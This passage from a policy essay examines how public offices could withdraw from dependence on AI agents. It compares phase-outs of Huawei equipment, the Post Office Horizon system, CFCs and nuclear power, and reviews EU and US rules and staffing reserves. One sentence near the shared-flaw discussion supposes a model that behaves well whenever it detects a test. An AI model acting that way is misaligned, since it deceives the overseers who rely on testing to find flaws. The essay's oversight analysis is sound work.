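| Finding workers | 9% | 15% |
| Weather | 4% | 15% |
| Permits and access to sites | – | 11% |

Some of the increase may have arisen because carriers stop sending updates once they certify that they have finished, which gives those with the hardest projects more weight in the later figures. But carriers also said that competition for the same equipment had made it scarcer. A government that ordered every benefits office to give up AI agents in the same month would create a similar shortage of caseworkers.

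The FCC's $4.98 billion covers removal, replacement and disposal together, so it doesn't show how much each part cost. Taking down a radio is a fairly small job if nobody needs the service afterwards. A carrier that wants to keep its customers has to buy, install and test the new radio and move calls over before it can remove the old one. The main delays the FCC lists involve this replacement work. The program was a switch of suppliers, since it replaced one manufacturer's equipment with another's and no official suggested ending rural cell service.

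By late May 2026 the FCC had approved about $1.5 billion in claims, or 30 percent of the accepted estimates. Level 3, a large network company whose applications the FCC initially rejected for lack of funds, has until May 2027 to finish. The program will therefore end at least seven years after the original law, even though alternatives to Huawei's equipment were on the market from the start.

### Britain's deadline of 2027

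Britain, by contrast, made phone companies pay for removing their Huawei equipment. In July 2020 the government told them to stop buying Huawei equipment for 5G, the newest generation of mobile networks, by the end of that year, and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. It estimated that its restrictions on Huawei would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years in total.

A seven-year deadline lets a company wait for much of its equipment to wear out. Suppose a radio costs £10,000 and lasts eight years. Replacing it after seven years wastes £1,250 of its value, while replacing it after one year wastes £8,750. But a longer deadline also leaves the suspected danger in place for longer. Britain reduced this danger by setting earlier deadlines for the core of the network, where equipment handles the most sensitive functions. BT, the country's largest operator, missed the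 end-of-2023 deadline for the core.

The final deadline is a year away, so it is too early to say whether the British approach worked better. Britain's large operators could also afford replacements more easily than a rural American carrier with a few thousand customers. For AI, the British schedule suggests withdrawing agents first from the tasks where a flaw would do the most damage, and letting contracts for less sensitive work run out.

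### Horizon and the people it accused

Horizon is the accounting and sales system that the UK Post Office has used in its branches since 1999. Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company, supplied it. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, had to make up any shortfall between the cash they held and the amount Horizon recorded.

Horizon sometimes recorded the wrong amount of cash for a branch. In 2015, at a branch in Dalmellington in Scotland, the screen stayed open after a user recorded receiving £8,000 in cash, and each further key press recorded the same £8,000 again. The system eventually showed £32,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

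More than 900 sub-postmasters were wrongly prosecuted after Horizon made it look as if money was missing, according to the BBC's *Post Office Horizon IT contract extended for another year*. Some went to prison, and many lost their homes or businesses. The Post Office, which brought most of the cases itself, kept insisting that the system was reliable. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and sub-postmasters had little access to the records that could have provided that evidence.

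In December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls, and that its original version was "not remotely robust". Branches still use a later version. The judge considered the version in use at the time far more robust than its predecessors. Even so, more than half of the sub-postmasters in a 2024 survey for the public inquiry reported unexplained discrepancies since 2020.

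### Why Horizon is still running

In an official notice, *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), the Post Office explained why it could not easily leave Fujitsu. Horizon is written in outdated versions of programming languages and combines five systems, for banking, mail, retail, financial services and government services. Its parts are so closely connected that changing one is difficult, and no product on the market meets all the Post Office's needs without a lot of adaptation. A hasty change of contractor could interrupt service and lose knowledge that only Fujitsu's staff have.

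The Post Office had a legal reason to stress these difficulties. Procurement rules allowed it to extend the contract without competition only if changing contractors was impractical for technical or economic reasons. Six months later it chose the consulting firm Accenture to take over running Horizon, which suggests that the obstacle was mainly a lack of time and preparation.

The Post Office had for years done too little to prepare for leaving Horizon. In July 2024 Dan Walton, who managed the Post Office account at Fujitsu, complained in a letter that the Post Office was seeking another extension when it should have been planning its exit (Walton (2024), in *Letter from Dan Walton to Simon Oldnall*). He asked it to appoint someone to prepare a plan. Fujitsu had its own reasons to put this in writing, since the scandal had badly damaged its reputation. But it was pressing the Post Office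 to leave, so it was clearly not the main obstacle to leaving.

The Post Office had tried to write its own replacement, called New Branch IT, which it expected to finish by March 2024 for £200 million. Delays pushed the estimated cost as high as £2 billion, according to Asian Trader's *Post Office renews Fujitsu deal; Scandal's oldest victim slams 'paltry' compensation*, and the Post Office abandoned the project. Another obstacle was that the Post Office did not fully own Horizon's software. It bought some of the rights only in 2023, for £10 million, as Asian Trader also reported.

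The Post Office has repeatedly extended Fujitsu's Horizon contract. A 2021 Post Office notice gave March 2024 as the end date, with an option for one more year. Extensions moved the date to March 2026 and then March 2027, and the Post Office has now agreed dates for a handover in summer 2027. Each extension looked modest. The latest added £41 million, which the Post Office described as 4.8 percent of the original contract value of about £847 million. But the total had reached almost £2.5 billion, nearly three times the original. Someone who only compares another year of the old system with an immediate and risky replacement may choose another year every time.

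The summer 2027 date is only for the change in who runs Horizon. Accenture will take over the existing system and build part of its successor, while OneView Commerce will supply the new software for branch counters, according to the Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*. In 2024 the Post Office expected Horizon to need support until about 2030, as reported in PublicTechnology's *Post Office to issue 2026 tenders for £120m Horizon deals* (2024). If that holds, branches will still be using it about a decade after the court's ruling. The Pentagon replaced Claude in seven months partly because it could keep much of the surrounding software. Replacing Horizon means replacing that kind of software, which banks and government services connect to.

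Nearly all the cost of leaving Horizon comes from replacing it and keeping it running in the meantime. The Post Office could switch it off in a day, but its branches could then no longer serve most of their customers. The contracts for running Horizon and replacing it are worth about £410 million before tax, according to TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*. That figure excludes what the Post Office spent on its failed attempt to build a replacement in-house. It also excludes the more than £600 million that, according to Asian Trader, the Post Office has paid for Horizon extensions since it began looking for other suppliers in 2012.

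The worst harm ended around 2015, when the Post Office largely stopped prosecuting sub-postmasters, although Horizon stayed in every branch. The Post Office could have stopped years earlier, without replacing any software, by refusing to treat Horizon's figures as proof of theft. Similarly, a benefits office that could not yet give up a flawed AI agent could let it keep sorting applications but require a caseworker to confirm every rejection or accusation of fraud. This would work only if the office still had caseworkers who could tell when the agent was wrong.

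The Post Office may also be replacing one dependence with another. In 2026 it awarded Accenture a separate contract without competition to keep running computing services that connect to Horizon and many other systems. It justified the award by saying "only Accenture could do this work" safely while preparing for another supplier to take over (Post Office).

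## What made withdrawals possible, and whether AI agents meet the conditions

Richer countries ended most CFC production nine years after agreeing to limit it, but the Post Office still uses Horizon seven years after a court found serious faults in it. Researchers who study phase-outs have tried to explain such differences, mostly because they want governments to phase out fossil fuels.

### Ways out of lock-in

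Cowan and Hulten (1996), in *Escaping Lock-in*, discuss six ways out: a crisis in the existing technology, regulation, a technological breakthrough, a change in taste, a niche market where a rival can grow, and new scientific results. Their example was the electric car. They doubted that drivers would give up gasoline quickly, partly because many other industries had grown up around the gasoline engine, but they thought regulation could create enough niche markets for electric cars to gain a foothold. In 2024 more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide were electric or plug-in hybrids. The shift away from gasoline has taken about thirty years so far, with a great deal of public money and much cheaper batteries.

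Breakthroughs, new tastes and niche markets usually lead people to adopt a newer technology. They could lead a benefits office to replace its AI system with a better one, but they are unlikely to bring back its caseworkers. A return to work without AI would more likely begin with a crisis or new evidence of harm, followed by regulation.

*Deliberate decline* (Rosenbloom and Rinscheid, 2020) argues that innovation alone will not displace entrenched systems, so governments also have to work to phase out the old technology. One reason is that people often add a new technology without giving up the old one. Some households, for example, used electric car subsidies to buy a second car (Trencher, Duygan and colleagues, 2025, *Decline by design*). Similarly, a government that paid to train caseworkers would keep an alternative to AI agents available, but offices might go on using the agents just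 as much.

Trencher and Duygan's team also compared 233 policies that ten high-emitting industrialized countries had adopted or planned to reduce carbon-intensive activities. Policies with stricter rules, faster schedules and wider coverage had larger estimated effects on emissions. The team found little evidence that targeting the old technology directly worked better than replacing it. A government that writes a strict rule may also be more determined to enforce it, so strictness may explain only part of the estimated effect.

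The broadest review is Trencher, Rinscheid and colleagues' *Phase-out*, which covers 870 papers published since 1970. State regulation was the most common instrument throughout. Concentrated industries such as nuclear power, fossil fuels and agrochemicals had often delayed or weakened phase-outs, and many papers recommended compensation and retraining. But the review found little research on which instruments work best. It also excluded papers on phase-outs with no environmental purpose, including those for national security, so it does not cover cases like Huawei.

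### Six cases compared

The research and the case histories suggest six conditions that could make a withdrawal easier.

| | Leaded gasoline, US | CFCs | Asbestos, US | Nuclear power, Germany | Huawei equipment, US | Horizon, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable substitute | Yes | Yes, after some development | For most uses | Yes, but much of it was coal | Yes | Not yet |
| Harm seen and traced | Yes, by the 1970s | Yes, by 1988 | Yes, decades before the first ban | Not in Germany | No, only suspected | Yes, by 2019 |
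| Few producers, or producers who gain | Few, and some refiners gained | Few, and DuPont gained | No | Few, but they lost | Few, and rivals gained | One, which wanted to leave |
| Staged deadlines or exemptions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after the first closures | Yes, with extensions | Only dates that kept moving |
| Compensation for leaving | No | For poorer countries | No | About €2.4 billion | Yes, but years late | No |
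| Surviving older capacity | Little by 1973 | Little | Little | Yes, coal and gas plants | Little | No |
| Time taken | About 22 years | 9 years in richer countries | Unfinished 37 years after the first ban | 12 years from 2011 | Unfinished after 6 years | Unfinished 7 years after the ruling |

All three finished withdrawals had a usable substitute, few producers and staged deadlines. The Huawei program met the same conditions and is still unfinished, so they don't guarantee a quick result. Horizon is the only case without a ready substitute, and every branch still uses it.

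Proof of harm seems to matter less than one might expect. Germany closed reactors that had never had a major accident, and the United States ordered the removal of Huawei equipment because of what it might make possible. The 1989 asbestos ban failed despite very good evidence. A government can therefore withdraw a technology on suspicion if the law allows it and users have an alternative.

The speed of a withdrawal appears to depend most on whether older capacity survives. Germany shut eight reactors within months because other power plants could generate more. American companies could stop making leaded gasoline for most of 1925 because drivers could still buy unleaded, but by 1973 carmakers had designed engines around lead.

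Producers matter because they can keep a product in use long after a substitute has been shown to work. Japan was the first country to finish phasing out leaded gasoline, in 1986, and Algeria was the last, in 2021. In the 1990s Octel, which made the lead additive, distributed brochures warning that some older cars risked engine damage without it, according to Peter Newman's chapter in Koretsky and Stegmaier's *Technologies in Decline*. Newman campaigned against leaded gasoline and is not a neutral source, but technical difficulty does not easily explain the 35 years between Japan's phaseout and Algeria's. RMI's *making deep decarbonization a reality* reports that the largest producer of CFCs could sell the replacements, which in many uses turned out to cost little or no more.

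Compensation can work before a withdrawal as well as after it. *The political economy of actively phasing out harmful industries* (McDowall, 2022) compares three industries whose workers stood to lose from a policy change. American tobacco farmers had long helped cigarette companies resist higher taxes, but 73 percent of those in one survey said they would accept them if the money helped them stop growing tobacco. The government later paid growers about $3 billion over ten years as it ended their subsidy. In Quebec, by contrast, the authorities supported asbestos mines until 2012 and offered the mining towns help with new industries only afterwards.

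The Quebec mines stopped work almost as soon as they lost their subsidy. Ending a subsidy takes a product out of use when few people would buy it at full price. Offices would keep paying for AI agents that do a $30 task for $3, even without a subsidy.

### Missing failures

Six cases can't show which of six conditions is essential, and the choice of cases makes things worse. People mostly write histories of phase-outs that happened. Suppose governments try to withdraw 100 technologies and succeed with 30, and that 27 of the 30 had a substitute. That looks decisive, until someone finds that 63 of the 70 failures had one too. The share is 90 percent in both groups, so the substitute made no difference. (The numbers are invented.)

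Sweden's nuclear phase-out is one of the failures. After a referendum in 1980, parliament planned to close every reactor by 2010. Two reactors closed early, but in 2010 parliament voted to allow new ones. *From terminating to transforming* (Rinscheid, Rosenbloom and colleagues, 2021) cites Sweden as a warning that a phase-out may not last if a government does too little to develop alternatives. The paper also describes completed withdrawals that left people dependent on something similar. Britain gave up coal power but still relies heavily on natural gas. After governments banned the pesticide DDT, the use of other pesticides grew substantially.

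Some technologies are so entrenched that no government tries to remove them, so they don't appear even in a list of failed withdrawals. The six cases therefore probably make withdrawal look easier than it is. They are also biased in the other direction, because easy withdrawals attract few historians. In the 1940s, for example, thousands of American shoe shops used X-ray machines to check the fit of shoes. States began to ban the machines in the 1950s, and they disappeared without much trouble because shop assistants could still check the fit by hand.

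### Easy to switch off, slow to replace

AI agents are in some ways easier to withdraw than everything in the table. They usually run on their supplier's computers, so removing them doesn't require taking equipment off towers or dismantling reactors. A supplier could disable a faulty model for all its customers within minutes. Only a few companies make the leading models, so a government that wanted to stop one would deal with far fewer firms than the US government did in replacing Huawei's equipment.

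These advantages are greatest for a version rollback. The substitute already exists, people have used it recently, and returning to it costs the supplier little. The office can also check whether the old version lacks the flaw by running last month's applications through both versions and comparing the results. The office needs no compensation or staged deadlines unless it relies on something only the newer version can do.

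Switching suppliers also meets most of the conditions. Rival companies gain from the switch, as they did when the Pentagon gave up Claude, and will help the office make it. But the office has no older capacity to fall back on unless it has kept a second supplier's system connected, so switching takes weeks or months. Staged deadlines help because the office can move its riskiest tasks first.

Neither helps if all the leading models have the same flaw, and such a flaw would be harder to find. If two models wrongly reject the same applicants, comparing them won't reveal the error. To find it, the office would need decisions that people had made without AI, and an office whose 20 caseworkers are all busy with appeals has very few of those. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test would be even harder to catch.

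A major advantage of returning to work without AI is that the substitute already exists. Chemists had to develop replacements for CFCs, but offices decided claims with people and ordinary software for decades. The hypothetical office, however, doesn't have enough people. If 300 offices like it had to give up their agents, they would immediately need 24,000 more caseworkers. At $30 per application and ten applications a day, a caseworker costs about $75,000 a year, so the additional staff would cost $1.8 billion a year, less about $225 million saved on agents.

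No AI company would gain from such a return, because they would all lose their customers at once. That gives them all a reason to argue, as Octel did, that users can't manage without the product, and they might be right about some users.

Compared with the six cases, though, a return to work without AI looks quick. The hypothetical office needed about two and a half years, while the fastest completed withdrawal in the table took nine. Training caseworkers seems easier than replacing a country's nuclear power, so dependence on AI probably wouldn't make withdrawal impossible. The stronger reason for concern is that withdrawal could be too slow. Lead, CFCs and asbestos did their damage gradually, so a slow phase-out still prevented most of the future harm. A plan that takes two and a half years would be of little use if AI agents had a flaw that could cause a catastrophe next month.

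The ease of switching AI off can be a danger. Nobody could remove Germany's reactors or Huawei's radios overnight, so governments had to think about replacements first. An AI service can stop the day a regulator or supplier decides it should, leaving the office with 800 undecided applications that evening. A chapter in Koretsky and Stegmaier distinguishes a phase-out from an abrupt ban because a phase-out gives people time to adapt. An office that uses AI agents may have to adapt before anyone knows of a flaw.

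Central control is also limited once a company publishes a model's weights, because anyone with suitable computers can then keep and run a copy that no supplier can switch off. Storing weights locally protects an office against losing its supplier, but a government that wanted to stop the model would have to find every copy.

### Rights to leave a supplier

European law already gives customers some help with leaving a supplier. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers cloud services, probably including most AI agents that run on a supplier's computers. The supplier can require at most two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to help move the customer's data and other digital assets, or up to seven months if it can show 30 days is technically unfeasible. From January 12, 2027, it can no longer charge for the switch. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed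 changes to the act as part of a package to cut business costs, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*.

Suppliers bear most of the direct cost and may pass some of it on through higher prices. The Data Act's rules are too new for good evidence, but similar rules have worked elsewhere. In 1993 American businesses gained the right to keep their toll-free numbers when they changed phone companies. The economist Brian Viard found that AT&T then cut its margins on toll-free service, which suggests that customers had become more willing to leave. The Data Act should likewise make switching suppliers cheaper, but an office that wants to stop using AI gains only the ability to take its records with it.

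The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets stricter requirements for banks and other financial firms. They need an exit plan for every outside IT service that supports a critical or important function. They must document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move the work to another supplier or back in-house.

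Because an "in-house" alternative can still use AI, a bank could satisfy the rule by planning to run its own copy of a model and still have no protection against a flaw in that model. A regulator could fix this by requiring one of the alternatives to work without any AI model, at least for the most important tasks.

A written plan would be cheap for the benefits office, at about $37,500 for two people working three months. Testing costs more but is more important. In April 2018, after years of planning, the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system. Many of its 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts, and service didn't return to normal until December. Regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million, partly for failures in how it had managed the move. This is evidence that plans can fail without enough testing, but it doesn't show that DORA's plans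 will succeed. Horizon is weak evidence in their favor, since the Post Office had no adequate exit plan and kept extending its contract.

### Powers to order a withdrawal

The EU's AI Act lets national authorities order a company to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk and breaks the rules. The company has at most 15 working days to comply. A recall can include disabling a system that customers already use. For general-purpose models, such as those behind most agents, the Commission can ask the supplier to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a company that refuses. The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers over these models since August 2, 2026, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026).

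An AI system that decides who is eligible for public benefits counts as high-risk under the act. An office that uses one must suspend it and inform the supplier if it has reason to think the system is dangerous. But the EU has postponed most duties for such systems to December 2, 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presented the changes as a simplification that keeps the law's main provisions. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the delay only gives the EU more time. Offices can keep adopting agents until then, so more will depend on them when the duty to suspend takes effect.

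Nobody has yet tested these powers on an AI system that many public offices depend on. Italy's block on ChatGPT, under data protection law, shows that a European regulator can act within days when little is at stake. Using the powers on a system that offices depend on could be very expensive, and the act doesn't require those offices to keep enough caseworkers to carry on without it. A regulator who knew that an order would stop benefit payments might well hesitate to give it.

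In the United States, the AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises organizations to decide in advance who can deactivate an AI system and how, and to plan for retiring systems safely. It also tells them to consider workable alternatives that don't use AI, which comes closer than the EU rules do to preparing for a return to work without AI. Following the framework would take the benefits office some staff time. But it is voluntary, and there is no good evidence on how many organizations have rehearsed a shutdown because of it.

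### Staging the subsidy

Staged subsidies for AI agents are only a proposal so far, but governments have staged other programs. In the late 1990s Mexico introduced Progresa, which paid poor families to send their children to school and to clinics. The government chose 506 villages for a trial, started payments in 320 of them in 1998, and began in the other 186 more than a year later. It picked at random which villages came first, so researchers could show that the payments kept more children in school. A government could test AI agents for harm in the same way.

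Delaying adoption can be expensive. The hypothetical office used to spend $7.5 million a year on 100 caseworkers. It now spends $1.5 million on 20 caseworkers and $750,000 on agents, saving $5.25 million a year. If the government made half of the 300 offices wait a year, it would give up nearly $790 million in savings. In return, it would learn about harm from the agents and still have 150 fully staffed offices during that year. But once the last office had adopted agents and let staff go, the government would be no better able to withdraw the agents.

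The defenders a subsidy creates can also be useful. According to WRI's *Breaking Carbon Lock-In through Innovation and Decline*, support for wind and solar power created groups with a financial interest in clean energy, and these groups later pressed for stronger climate policy. If the government spent part of an AI subsidy on keeping caseworkers practiced at working without AI, it would create a group with a reason to defend that option.

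### Keeping people who can do the work

Working regularly without automation is already common in aviation, where pilots sometimes turn off the autopilot to stay in practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. They could still control the aircraft fairly well by hand, but had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display. The study had no comparison group of pilots who had never used automation, but it suggests that an office should have people practice the judgment a case requires as well as the typing.

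If each of the 20 caseworkers spent one day a week deciding ordinary claims without AI, the office would have to hire four more people to cover their usual work. This would cost $300,000 a year, or about 6 percent of what the office saves by using agents. The caseworkers would decide about 10,000 claims a year this way. If the agents also processed those claims, and nobody saw their answers until the caseworkers had decided, the office could compare the two sets of decisions. An error that affected one claim in 1,000 would show up about ten times a year, even if every company's model made it. Few other measures could both reveal a shared flaw and help the office cope with it.

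The evidence that such practice preserves unaided skill is still thin, since it comes mainly from models that assume practice works.

The office could also turn its agents off for one day each quarter. About 800 applications would wait until the next morning, when the agents could catch up. The test would cause little disruption and would quickly show whether the old software still runs and whether anyone can still log in to it.

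Twenty practiced caseworkers can still decide only 200 applications a day, so the office would need a reserve. It could pay 80 former caseworkers $300 a day for ten days of practice a year, plus $2,000 each for agreeing to come back in an emergency. This would cost $400,000 a year, or 8 percent of what the office saves. If they all returned within 20 working days, the queue would reach 16,000 applications instead of 100,000. Reserves for all 300 offices would cost $120 million a year, much less than delaying half of them by a year. However, a reserve would not help anyone find out whether the agents do harm.

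Paying to keep machines in reserve has worked. From 2016, Germany paid owners roughly €230 million a year to keep several old coal-fired power units closed but ready to restart within about ten days. When Russian gas ran short in 2022, five of the units went back into service.

People are less dependable, because they take other jobs, move away or forget how to do the work. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Britain gave tens of thousands of former doctors and nurses permission to practice again, but hospitals put only a minority of the volunteers to work. If just half of the 80 former caseworkers came back, the office could decide 600 applications a day, and its queue would grow by 400 a day. No government appears to require such a reserve for work it has handed to AI agents. Setting one up would cost least while the former caseworkers still remember the job.
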